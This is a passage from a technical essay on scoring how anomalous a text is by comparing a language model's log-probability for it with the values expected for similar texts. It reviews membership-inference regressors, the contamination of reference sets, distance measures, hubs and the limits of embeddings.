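The raw loss and the zlib correction were close to useless at this rate, while the regressors found a substantial share of the training texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the regressors and the better version of LiRA found nearly the same share on AG News (34.2% and 33.8%), and LiRA found more on XSum (77.0% against 72.7%). The 0.1% figures are less precise than they look, because AG News had only 11,213 test texts from outside the training data, and 0.1% of them is 11 texts.

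Training one regressor on XSum took 0.64 hours, and training one of these reference models took 13.31 hours. Five regressors therefore needed 6% of the time that four reference models did. But four is very few for LiRA, which deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64. With eight reference models, LiRA identified 28.9% of the WikiText training texts at the 0.1% rate and overtook the regressors. Preparing those models took 110 hours, compared with 3.4 for the regressors. (A newer method avoids training reference models altogether by using the model before fine-tuning as its only reference, as described in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026).)

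The regressors had a clearer advantage when no closely related reference model was available. Against Llama-7b on WikiText, no version of LiRA identified more than 2.1% of the training texts at the 0.1% rate, even with eight reference models from the Pythia or OPT families. Small OPT regressors identified 18.0%, although OPT and Llama have different tokenizers. A regressor doesn't have to resemble the large model, because it only has to predict that model's scores.

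Zhang and colleagues also trained regressors to predict zlib-corrected scores instead of plain log-probabilities. The results changed little on two datasets but were much worse on XSum, at 25.9% compared with 36.9% for plain log-probabilities. The regressor already adjusts for difficulty, so a crude zlib correction beforehand seems unnecessary.

### When the regressor predicts too well

Larger regressors identified more training texts. On XSum, the share identified at the 0.1% rate rose from 30.3% with 70 million parameters to 36.9% with 160 million and 40.4% with 410 million. This trend could reverse for anomaly detection.

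A model always gives the same text the same log-probability, so a regressor that was an exact copy of the model would leave every residual at zero, however strange the text. Residuals exist only because the regressor misses something that affects the log-probability. This is useful in membership inference, because a regressor trained on texts from outside the large model's training data has no information about which other texts that model memorised. But a text's strangeness is present in its words, so a regressor that takes the whole text as input may correctly predict a very low log-probability for gibberish. The residual would then be small, and the gibberish would look normal for its kind.

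The misspelling feature caused the same problem in nearest-neighbour regression, but there one could remove that feature. A regressor based on a language model builds its own features, and it's hard to tell which ones it uses. One could instead restrict its input, for example to the rest of the document when judging a single paragraph. One could also train it only on normal texts and hope that it doesn't extrapolate correctly to strange ones. There seems to be no published test of either method on log-probabilities.

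### Probes on a model's internal vectors

Predicting each token's log-probability only from the tokens before it would partly solve this problem, because the prediction couldn't depend on the token being judged. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) made a related prediction with linear probes in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal vector, with the weights chosen to predict something.

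Their probes used a small model's vectors to predict whether a much larger model would be confident about the next token, meaning its entropy would be close to zero. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may have high entropy because it hasn't learned the fact, while a large model's entropy is close to zero. After "Vänern is", any model should have high entropy, because many continuations are reasonable.

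The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well just by repeating the small model's uncertainty. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes on tokens for which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band. They also balanced the data so that a probe could not find the answer from the preceding token alone. With the 7- and 65-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, the probes reached an AUROC above 90% on Wikipedia articles newer than the models. Probes trained only on Wikipedia still exceeded 80% on other text, such as computer code.

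These figures come from an easier task than the one in practice, because the test left out tokens for which the large model was neither clearly confident nor about as unsure as the small one. The probes also predicted another model's entropy rather than the log-probability of the token that came next. Still, the results show that a model's vectors contain information about how predictable a text is beyond what its own entropy reveals. A similar probe could predict the scoring model's own log-probability at each position, and it would need very little extra compute because the model already computes these vectors when it scores the text.

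Like the entropy correction, such a probe could still adapt to gibberish as the text goes on, so the residuals would be largest near the start of a strange passage.

### Texts unlike the training data

A regressor returns a mean and a spread for any input, even a Spanish recipe when it was trained only on English court reports. A single regressor's output may not show that the prediction is a guess. With retrieval, the distance to the nearest neighbours gives some warning. Disagreement among several regressors can also give warning, but Zhang and colleagues trained all five of theirs from the same starting model on the same texts, so the regressors may well make the same mistake.

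Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, measured how well regressors work on kinds of items missing from their training data. They studied this because an auditor may need to check whether a model was trained on child sexual abuse material, which the auditor can't legally hold. They removed one or more classes of ordinary data, trained the regressor and the reference models on the rest, and tested them on the missing classes.

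On CIFAR-100 images, the regressors identified 3.8% of the training images in missing classes at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 1.4% for LiRA and 1% for guessing. In the text experiment, the target was a GPT-2 model that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 groups, and two groups were missing at a time. The regressors identified up to six times as many training posts as the reference models did. Reference models do badly here because a classifier not trained on a group gives that group's label almost no probability, so any confidence from the target model looks like memorisation. A language model used as a reference would probably do less badly, since it gives some probability to any text.

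These results are less reassuring for anomaly detection than they seem, because Thaker and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on the missing class itself. If a regressor's predictions for that class are all too high by 0.5, every residual shifts equally and the ranking within the class stays the same. In a stream of mixed texts, the same error would make every text of the unfamiliar kind look anomalous. On ImageNet, the regressors also identified a smaller share of the training images in missing classes, about 3.8% compared with 9.0% when they had seen all classes.

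Thaker and colleagues also prove when a threshold keeps its false-positive rate on a new mixture of items. The result covers regressors whose prediction is a weighted sum of features. Each combination of features and score has one frequency in the new mixture and another in the training data. If the ratio of the first to the second is also a weighted sum of the features, the rate carries over. For example, suppose patents rise from 10% to 50% of all texts, while the mix of texts within patents and within the rest stays the same. The ratio is then 5 for patents and 0.56 for everything else, which a constant and one feature that marks patents are enough to express. If the training data contained no patents, the ratio would be infinite and the theorem would not apply.

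### Choosing between a regressor and neighbours

The language-model regressors were trained on at least 50,000 texts. On ImageNet, cutting the data from about 400 images per class to 10 lowered the true-positive rate from 9.0% to 3.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%. No comparable measurements exist of how much data retrieval needs. Retrieval can give an estimate from a few hundred texts, but the earlier calculation suggests that the estimate improves slowly when texts vary in many ways. A regressor that starts as a language model has already learned which features of text matter for prediction, so it should make better use of a large collection.

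Retrieval also lets an investigator inspect the neighbours, whereas a regressor gives only an expected value and a spread. If the invoice for forty pianos gets an ordinary residual because its neighbours all come from piano dealers, the investigator can see the mistake and choose other invoices for comparison.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval is also easier to update than a regressor. Adding a new kind of document only requires scoring some examples and storing them with their features. Removing a garbled or confidential text is just as simple. A regressor needs further training in both cases, though this is not a great burden, since training five regressors takes about three hours. If the scoring model itself changes, both methods need new log-probabilities for all their texts, and the regressor also needs retraining.

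The methods can be combined by using the regressor for the expectation, then retrieving the new text's neighbours and looking at their residuals. If ten similar texts have an average residual of −0.5, the regressor predicts too high a log-probability for texts of this kind, and a new residual of −0.6 is not unusual. This uses the neighbours only to correct the regressor's error, which may vary less from text to text than log-probability does.

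## What goes wrong when the similar texts were in the training data?

Retrieval and trained regressors both need reference texts that the language model has never trained on. A model gives its training texts higher log-probabilities than new texts of the same kind, so an expected log-probability based on training texts is too high and makes ordinary new texts look anomalous. Training on a near-copy of the text being judged raises that text's own log-probability, which can hide an anomaly.

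### Two opposite errors

Suppose a court report has five neighbours, and the model would give them log-probabilities of −2.9, −2.7, −2.8, −2.6 and −3.0 if it had never seen them. Suppose also that training on an ordinary report raises that report's log-probability by 0.4, and that training on a near-copy of a strange report raises the strange report's log-probability by 0.7, because the model has more to learn from the near-copy.

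| Report to be judged | Observed | Expected | Spread | Standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean neighbours | −2.90 | −2.80 | 0.16 | −0.6 |
| Ordinary, model trained on all five neighbours | −2.90 | −2.40 | 0.16 | −3.2 |
| Strange, clean neighbours | −3.60 | −2.80 | 0.16 | −5.1 |
| Strange, model trained on two of the neighbours | −3.60 | −2.64 | 0.36 | −2.6 |
| Strange, model trained on a near-copy of the report | −2.90 | −2.80 | 0.16 | −0.6 |

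Once the model has trained on the ordinary report's neighbours, the report looks anomalous. Using more neighbours wouldn't help, because they all have the same bias. Leave-one-out cross-validation wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it predicts trained-on texts from other trained-on texts, so its errors are the same as for a clean reference set.

If the model has trained on only two of the neighbours (here the ones at −2.7 and −2.6), the spread more than doubles and the strange report stands out less. Reference texts collected from the web probably include both texts the model has trained on and texts it hasn't.

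In the last row, the strange report looks ordinary because the model has learned its oddities from the copy. This could happen with a hoax that circulated widely before training. But a near-copy hides only the oddities it shares with the new text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) took training texts of up to 200 words and replaced a single token in each with a random one. They then applied a membership test that subtracts a reference model's score, with the threshold set so that 10% of ordinary new texts were wrongly classed as training texts. Fewer than 1% of the altered texts were classed as training texts, so a forged word in a memorised document should still lower its score noticeably.

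### Neighbours that are too close or too far away

The most direct evidence on neighbours and memorisation comes from images. Rita and colleagues replace LiRA's reference models with neighbouring images. They fit a normal distribution to the model's scores for those neighbours and calculate how unlikely the test image's score would be under it. They have to assume that scores change smoothly between similar images, so that an unseen image close to the test image should score about as the test image would have if the model had never trained on it.

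A neighbour that is too far from the test image is a poor guide to its difficulty. A neighbour can also be too close, because memorising an image raises the scores of very similar images, even ones outside the training data. This makes the expected score too high and weakens the sign of memorisation. Rita and colleagues altered a training image with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Copies made at a strength of 0.45 scored like training images, while those made at 0.75 scored more like images the model had not seen.

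The best distance between an image and its neighbours differs from image to image. An image that the model memorises easily needs more distant neighbours than one it hardly memorises. Rita and colleagues found no way to set the distance in advance and consider this the method's main limitation.

They tried two sources of neighbours:

- **Retrieved neighbours** come from the test set, which the model never trained on. For each image, they took the most similar test images of the same class, measured by the cosine similarity of embeddings.
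- **Generated neighbours** are versions of the image itself, altered by Stable Diffusion at strengths from 0.55 to 0.85.

Each kind also has a variant that uses an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The early checkpoint scores the neighbours and the finished model scores the test image. Because the early checkpoint has memorised little, it gives even close neighbours scores typical of unseen images.

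The experiment covered 500 test images in each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a similar dataset. For each dataset, Rita and colleagues trained 64 models without any defence against memorisation, and repeated this with two defences, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD. DP-SGD adds noise during training and gives a formal privacy guarantee. The table gives the share of training images identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

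| Standard of comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10, RelaxLoss | CIFAR-10, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 99.3% | 22.9% | 1.1% | 0.65% |
| Retrieved neighbours | 78.9% | 74.9% | 65.2% | 20.2% | 0.53% |
| Retrieved, early checkpoint | 81.1% | 99.0% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 0.71% |
| Generated neighbours | 82.6% | 95.9% | 70.8% | 20.0% | 1.97% |
| Generated, early checkpoint | 85.0% | 99.0% | 79.1% | 21.5% | 2.51% |
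| Reference models (LiRA) | 97.0% | 99.7% | 91.3% | 69.2% | 12.2% |

On undefended CIFAR-10 models, correcting the score with retrieved neighbours alone gave most of LiRA's improvement over the uncorrected score. But this correction beat the uncorrected score in only four of the nine combinations of dataset and defence. On CIFAR-100, the undefended models memorised so much that the uncorrected score identified nearly every training image, and subtracting the neighbours' scores made the results worse. Scoring the neighbours with an early checkpoint brought performance back to 99.0%, which suggests that memorisation had distorted their scores.

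With DP-SGD, correcting with retrieved neighbours did worse than no correction on all three datasets at this false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, however, it raised the measured privacy leakage (empirical ε), which depends on the whole ranking, from 1.29 to 1.49. The correction therefore improved the ranking overall but not at the top, which is the part that matters when false alarms must be rare.

The results for generated neighbours are somewhat optimistic, because they are the best from 36 combinations of generator settings. Rita and colleagues also chose the checkpoint that revealed the most. An auditor who doesn't know the right answers couldn't make either choice as well. The deliberately wrong labels on the test images increased memorisation too. Rita and colleagues left language models to future work, so none of these figures measures how well retrieved texts would do.

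Galli, Melis and Cucinotta (2024) ran a small test of generated neighbours on text in *Noisy Neighbors*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and made ten neighbours of each text by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens. The AUROC was 72.7%, close to the 75.3% they got from ten reference models. The AUROC had a single sharp peak at one noise level, so distance seems to matter for text as well. Finding that peak requires some texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

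### What the remedies cost

The cleanest remedy is to set some texts aside before training and use only those as the reference set. This takes little effort for people who train or fine-tune the model themselves. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so users of their models have to rely on texts written after the developer stopped collecting data. These texts are suitable for judging a stream of current documents, which are equally new to the model. They are unsuitable for judging older documents, because the model predicts recent topics less well and an anomalous older document might look ordinary by comparison.

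Another remedy is to remove reference texts that overlap with the training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They kept a text only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) occurred in that data. This method requires a searchable index of the whole training corpus. It also left no texts from two sources, arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code.

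Strict filtering can also introduce the opposite bias, because ordinary new texts share many phrases with the training data. In a set of biomedical papers, Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in a new text also occurred in the training data. When they kept only new texts with at most 20% overlap, the AUROC of the raw loss rose from 50.6% to 78.0%. The filtered texts were therefore much harder for the model to predict than typical new ones. A reference set of such texts would make the expected log-probability too low and hide anomalies. Removing only near-copies is safer.

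Exact matching misses reworded copies, which also contribute to memorisation. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), 10% of the sequences that occur 32 times in the Pile, a large public training corpus, also have more than 32 near-copies there. Developers who deduplicate their training data miss some copies for similar reasons. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that deduplication reduced memorisation of sequences repeated up to about 100 times, but not of those repeated more often. Software licences and other boilerplate are therefore likely to remain memorised.

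Early checkpoints avoid the need for new texts, but outsiders can rarely get them. They also predict all text less well than the finished model, so an expectation based on them is too low. This matters less when one only ranks items against each other, as Rita and colleagues did. For an anomaly score, one would have to correct for the average difference between the checkpoint and the finished model, and measuring that difference again requires some clean texts.

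An early checkpoint of a language model can also have memorised texts. The image models were trained on the same data many times, whereas a large language model is usually trained on most texts about once. Duan and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia on texts from the 100 most recent training steps. Membership tests worked best a few thousand steps into training and then gradually got worse, perhaps because a model trained on little data overfits it more. For a language model, the checkpoint therefore needs to predate training on the reference texts.

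### Differences in date and source

Choosing clean texts by date also misled researchers who were testing membership inference. A common design treated Wikipedia articles from before a model's training as training texts and later articles as new ones. A score can separate these groups by detecting recent topics, even if the model has memorised nothing.

Duan and colleagues measured this effect on the largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters). On Wikipedia, using the raw loss to distinguish training texts from new texts of the same period gave an AUROC of 51.6%, and subtracting a reference model's loss raised it to 57.9%. When they replaced the new texts with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the AUROCs rose to 68.0% and 79.6%, respectively. These later articles shared 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, compared with 39.3% for the earlier new articles.

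Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, showed that one can often separate such groups without using the language model. They trained a classifier to recognise training texts using only which words occur in them. On six datasets used in more than ten papers, it often did better than the membership tests those papers had proposed. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) likewise concludes that a leading test distinguished texts by the period they came from, rather than by whether they were in the training data. Meeus and colleagues recommend using random splits of the training data, or planting unique random sequences in it before training.

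Matching training and non-training texts on a single feature isn't enough to make them comparable. *Nob-MIAs* (2024) selected books so that the two groups had nearly the same n-gram overlap. A classifier that didn't use the language model still separated them with an AUROC of 82%, compared with 84% for randomly chosen books.

Shi and colleagues matched the groups more thoroughly, on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. Their word-based classifier then did no better than guessing. Of 15 membership tests that need no labelled examples, the zlib ratio did best, with an average AUROC of 68%. The researchers then replaced the matched training texts with randomly chosen ones from the same sources. On web pages about mathematics, this raised the AUROC of perplexity by 29 percentage points and lowered that of the zlib ratio by 31. A mismatch can therefore make a good method look bad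 or a bad method look good.

Anomaly detectors need the same check. If all the forged court reports in a test come from one year and all the genuine ones from another, a detector may only be recognising the year. Out-of-distribution detection, however, aims to find differences in source. The 79.6% that Duan and colleagues obtained is weak evidence about membership, but it is fair evidence that log-probability, corrected by a reference model, can pick out articles from a later period.

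### How much current language models memorise

Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) ran the most realistic recent test in *WildTrace*. They took a 7-billion-parameter model from the open Olmo 3 family through the three usual stages that follow pre-training: imitation of 2.15 million sample answers, training on 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. At each stage, they held back 250 random examples for each of four tasks and compared them with 250 examples used in training.

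The best of 12 membership tests, Min-K%++, had an average AUROC of 52.9%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The test that uses altered copies reached 51.2%, and the zlib ratio reached 51.3%. Subtracting the original Olmo 3 model's scores added at most two percentage points in the first stage, where training data were easiest to detect.

Differences between kinds of text were far larger. Perplexity separated coding examples from general questions with an AUROC of up to 90.8%, although the model had trained on neither. Comparing a text with similar texts should remove this kind of difference.

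The amount of training data made a big difference to memorisation. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 or 100,000 examples and scored each text by its least probable tokens:

| Training examples | AUROC, uncorrected | AUROC, minus the original model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 73% |

Memorisation was detectable in the raw scores with 10,000 examples, but with 100,000 it was visible only after subtracting the original model's score, which removes much of the variation in difficulty between texts. A reference set may therefore contain training texts even when raw scores look the same for training texts and new ones.

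These AUROCs roughly indicate how much trained-on reference texts would bias an anomaly score. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, perplexity had an average AUROC of 56% on pre-training data. If log-probabilities are normally distributed with the same spread for trained-on and unseen texts, training raised the average log-probability by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The 80% for 10,000 examples corresponds to about 1.2 standard deviations. Large models also memorise some material strongly. The eight most effective tests averaged 88% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 62% on general web text, although the web texts occurred more often in the training data.

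The bias matters more when the neighbours predict log-probability well. If they explain 75% of its variance, the residuals have half the spread of the raw log-probabilities, so a shift of 1.2 standard deviations becomes 2.4 in the standardised residual. If a company fine-tunes a model for several passes over 10,000 documents and then uses the same documents as its reference set, an average new document could score about −2.4. The company can avoid this by setting aside a few hundred documents before fine-tuning and using those as the reference set.

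## What do distances between texts capture, and what do they miss?

The distance measure determines which stored texts are used to estimate the expected log-probability. Even a clean reference set is of little use if the measure retrieves texts that are much easier to predict than the new one, or texts that are unusual in the same way.

### Three measures of distance

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them. Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the features vary and how they vary together, both of which the covariance matrix Σ records:

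Euclidean distance = ‖x − y‖

cosine similarity = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Mahalanobis distance² = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)

Suppose we describe texts by two scaled features, length and technical vocabulary. Each has a variance of 1, and longer texts tend to be more technical, so the features have a correlation of 0.8. A new contract scores 2.0 on length and 1.0 on technical vocabulary. The table compares it with three stored texts.

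| Stored text | Length | Technicality | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 2.5 | 0.5 | **0.71** | 0.965 | 1.58 |
| Treaty | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.24 | **1.000** | 2.24 |
| Lease | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 0.992 | **1.05** |

Each measure gives a different nearest neighbour to the contract. The letter is closest by straight-line distance. The treaty is closest by angle, because it is twice as long and twice as technical as the contract, so its vector points in the same direction. The lease is closest by Mahalanobis distance, because it is both longer and more technical than the contract, and length and technicality usually increase together. The letter is longer but less technical, which is unusual, so its Mahalanobis distance is larger.

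Euclidean distance and cosine similarity always rank texts by closeness in the same order if every vector has length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 × (1 − cosine). Many systems scale their embeddings this way, so the choice between them often doesn't affect the ranking.

Using the covariance can make a large difference. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured how far 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts lay from the average safe text. Euclidean distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 73.3%, while Mahalanobis distance, which uses the covariance, reached 94.4%.

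Mahalanobis distance still isn't necessarily the best choice for finding neighbours. It has the same form as the learned distance of Zheng and colleagues, ‖A(x − x′)‖², with A chosen so that AᵀA = Σ⁻¹, but Σ is computed from the features alone, without using the log-probabilities. Mahalanobis distance therefore gives the least weight to the direction in which the texts vary most. If that direction runs from chatty to technical, it may also be the best predictor of log-probability, and a learned distance would then give it more weight.

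### Nearly equal distances

With many features, the distances from one text to all the others tend to be nearly equal. Ganguly and colleagues found that 90% of 10,000 embeddings, each with 1,024 numbers, lay in a thin shell around their mean. The distances closely followed the distribution expected for 1,024 independent normal features. (This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since that distribution is almost a plain bell curve, and many sets of distances would fit it.)

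When texts are compared on many independent features, the closest stored text may be only slightly closer than the average one. Suppose there are 10,000 stored texts and 1,024 independent features, each with a variance of 1. The average stored text is about 45 units from a typical new one, and the closest is about 42 units away, only 7% closer. With two features, the closest text would be at about 1% of the average distance.

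The weights in nearest-neighbour regression can then go badly wrong. The formula given earlier, exp(−d²/σ²), sets σ to the standard deviation of the distances, which is about 0.9 here. A neighbour at 42.5 gets practically no weight compared with one at 42.0, so the expectation depends on a single text. Setting σ to 42 instead gives the two almost equal weights. A plain average of the k nearest texts is a safer default.

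Distances between real embeddings are less uniform because their coordinates are correlated and texts form groups. A patent's nearest neighbours are probably much closer to it than random texts are. Keeping only the directions in which the texts vary most, or using a learned distance, further reduces the problem of near-equal distances.

### Hubs and crowded embeddings

A hub is a stored text that is among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs arise because a text near the centre of the collection is slightly closer than average to everything, and when distances are nearly equal, that small difference is enough to make it a near neighbour of many texts. In the example above, a stored text at the average distance from the centre would be among the ten nearest neighbours of about 0.01% of new texts. For a stored text two standard deviations closer to the centre, the figure would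 be about 0.9%. If a hub is garbled or memorised, it distorts many expectations. To guard against this, one can count how often each stored text is retrieved and inspect the ones retrieved most often.

Bachlechner, Martone and Schillo (2023), in *Taken by Surprise*, propose a correction for a similar effect in single words, although they don't describe it in terms of hubs. They compared "dog" with other words using an ordinary embedding model:

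| Word | Cosine with "dog" | Average cosine with a dictionary | Standard deviation | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsatian | 0.849 | 0.770 | 0.022 | 100.0% |
| furry | 0.833 | 0.780 | 0.021 | 99.5% |
| potato | 0.850 | 0.805 | 0.020 | 98.7% |
| the | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.020 | 98.0% |

By cosine similarity, "dog" is closer to "the" and "potato" than to "Alsatian", a breed of dog. But "the" and "potato" are fairly close to every word. The surprise score of "potato" is the share of dictionary words that are less similar to "potato" than "dog" is. Bachlechner and colleagues estimate this share by assuming that the similarities are normally distributed, so the score depends on a standardised residual, calculated from similarities instead of log-probabilities. The residual is (0.850 − 0.805) / 0.020, or about 2.3, for "potato" and about 3.6 for "Alsatian", so "Alsatian" scores higher.

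To use the correction for retrieval, one would store the average and standard deviation of each reference text's similarity to the other reference texts, then rank the reference texts by their standardised similarity to the new text. The published evidence comes from a different task, assigning documents to categories without training examples. With one embedding model, the correction raised average accuracy over five datasets from 57.8% to 64.1%. Most of the gain came from film reviews, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 83.9%. With two other models, the average gains were 3.1 and 2.1 percentage points.

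The dictionary averages also show that embeddings can all point in similar directions. Vectors pointing in random directions would have an average cosine near zero, but these words average about 0.8 with the rest of the dictionary. The academic search engine described at the start recommended only documents with a cosine above 0.8. With this embedding model, more than half the dictionary would pass that cut-off for similarity to "potato". According to Ganguly and colleagues, embeddings from large language models are more evenly spread than those from earlier models, but a cut-off chosen for one model still may not suit another.

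Subtracting the average vector from every embedding is a simple remedy. Suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of a shared part with a squared length of 0.8 and an individual part with a squared length of 0.2. Two texts have a cosine of 0.8 if their individual parts are unrelated, and 0.9 if their individual parts have a cosine of 0.5. The subtraction removes the shared part, so the cosines become 0 and 0.5, which are much easier to tell apart. Euclidean distances stay the same because the subtraction shifts all the vectors equally.

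### Negation and numbers

Two texts can also have similar embeddings but differ in something important. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that, in models that match pictures with captions, adding "not" to a caption moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length. If both vectors have a length of 1, "a dog" and "not a dog" have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The shift was in a similar direction for different objects, and ranking pictures using that direction alone gave an AUROC of 70%. The vectors therefore contain information about negation, but this information has little effect on the similarity score.

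*Sentence Smith* (2025) reports similar evidence for text. Negation accounted for about 29% of the cases in which an altered sentence confused embedding models, while replacing a word with a broader term accounted for only about 9%. The models also often failed to detect when a word was swapped for its opposite.

Numbers are even harder for embedding models to capture. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each came with two answers that differed only in a number, such as stakes of 20% and 5%. An embedding model passed if the right answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question.

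Thirteen models averaged 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and smaller ones 51%. The average was 62% on decimals such as 0.8, where the best model reached 74%, but only 50% on four-digit whole numbers. The test is demanding, because a vector could distinguish 5% from 20% without placing the larger number closer to a question containing "over 15%". The results therefore show that cosine similarity compares quantities poorly, but the embeddings may still contain information about the numbers.

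When choosing neighbours, it can be useful for an embedding to miss details such as quantity. If an invoice for forty pianos has nearly the same embedding as an invoice for one, its neighbours are ordinary invoices. The odd quantity then doesn't affect the expected log-probability, but it still lowers the observed one, so it shows up in the residual, the difference between the two. An embedding that captured quantities accurately might instead retrieve other very large orders.

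### The reference class problem

The invoice belongs to many classes, including invoices, documents addressed to dentists, texts about pianos and texts of about a hundred words, and each class may have a different average log-probability. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. How probable something is depends on which class one puts it in, and the facts about the thing don't single out one class as correct.

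Suppose the invoice has a log-probability of −3.2:

| Compared with | Expected | Spread | Standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | −2.6 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| Letters and bills sent to dentists | −2.4 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| Invoices from piano dealers | −3.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

All three residuals are correct, but each compares the invoice with different texts. The invoice is surprising compared with other invoices or with a dentist's other post, but not compared with a piano dealer's paperwork. An investigator looking for fraud at the dental surgery wants the first or second comparison, while one auditing the piano dealer may want the third.

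The members of a narrow class resemble the text closely, but there are few of them, so the estimate is noisy. They also share more of what is unusual about the text, so the residual reflects less of it. In the extreme case, the class contains only the text itself and the residual is zero. Nearest-neighbour regression also involves choosing a class for every text, because the features and distance measure determine which texts count as similar. Whoever selects them usually doesn't look at the resulting classes.

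The features can be too coarse or too fine. The next table uses invented figures for four texts of the same length, drawn from a collection with an average log-probability of −3.0. The reference set includes some gibberish, which averages −10.0.

| Text | Observed | Residual using length | Residual using length and genre | Residual using length, genre and share of unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
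| Ordinary patent | −4.1 | −1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary dialogue | −2.4 | +0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Odd dialogue | −3.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Gibberish | −10.1 | −7.1 | −7.1 | −0.1 |

With length as the only feature, the residual is the raw log-probability plus a constant, so the ordinary patent looks stranger than the odd dialogue. Adding genre fixes this. The gibberish fits no genre, so its expected log-probability stays at the overall average. Adding the share of unknown words has the same effect as the misspelling feature mentioned earlier. The gibberish is then compared with other gibberish and its residual nearly disappears, which statisticians call masking.

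Masking requires both a feature that responds to the oddity and stored texts that share it, so removing either prevents it. A hand-made feature is easy to leave out, but an embedding mixes hundreds of properties, so with embeddings it is more practical to remove the odd texts from the reference set. The nearest neighbours of gibberish are then distant, ordinary texts. Their average log-probability is still a poor estimate, but it is no longer −10.

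### Distance as a detector of foreign text

Researchers have mostly tested distance as a detector by itself, classing a text as foreign if it is far from the normal ones, without using its neighbours' log-probabilities. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compared several such scores with perplexity on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile. The normal texts came from the Pile and the foreign ones from five other collections. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from the average normal text, and the k-NN score uses the distance to the nearest normal texts. The table gives AUROCs.

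| Score | 4chan posts | Annual reports | Covid articles | Clinical notes | Tweets | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 65.1% | 48.3% | 89.5% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 77.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 35.3% | 54.7% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 97.9% | 67.8% |
| k-NN | 39.3% | 59.4% | 70.6% | 75.6% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| AP-OOD | 88.0% | 68.1% | 91.8% | 86.4% | 99.1% | 86.7% |

Perplexity beat both ordinary distance scores on every collection except the annual reports. On 4chan posts, the distance scores did worse than guessing, which means the posts usually lay closer to the normal texts than other normal texts did. This may be because the Pile is so varied. It includes everything from code to medical papers, so its average vector doesn't represent any real kind of text, and many of its own documents lie far from it.

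AP-OOD, the method Hofmann and colleagues propose, has the best mean AUROC, but its lead is smaller at a practical threshold. When the threshold wrongly flags 5% of normal texts, AP-OOD misses 56% of the foreign ones on average, compared with 59% for perplexity, 76% for Mahalanobis distance and 90% for k-NN. On 4chan posts, AP-OOD misses 88% and perplexity 73%, although AP-OOD has a much better AUROC there.

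Distance did better than perplexity on another task, summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues took a model trained to summarise BBC news and gave it other articles, forum posts and chats. They measured the perplexity of the summaries the model wrote, not of the texts it read. The AUROC averaged 63.8% for perplexity, 86.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 88.5% for k-NN. In translation, perplexity did about as well as the ordinary distance scores, with 72.3% against 71.5% and 74.4%.

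Their explanation is that an article has many good summaries while a sentence has few good translations. A summary can have a low probability simply because the model had many acceptable ways to word it. Comparing its log-probability with the value expected for similar summaries might remove some of this effect, but the tests didn't include such a correction.

### What averaging loses

A language model produces one vector per token, and the usual way to get a single vector for a text is to average them. Hofmann and colleagues give a small example of how averaging can lose information. Every normal text has one token vector near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every foreign text has one near (−1, 1) and another near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance between the averages can separate them, even though their token vectors are entirely different.

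AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a direction w, each token z gets a weight proportional to exp(β z·w), so tokens that point along w count for more. Take w = (1, 1) and β = 1:

| Text | z·w for the two tokens | Weights | Weighted average of z·w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 and −2 | 0.982 and 0.018 | 1.93 |
| Foreign | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

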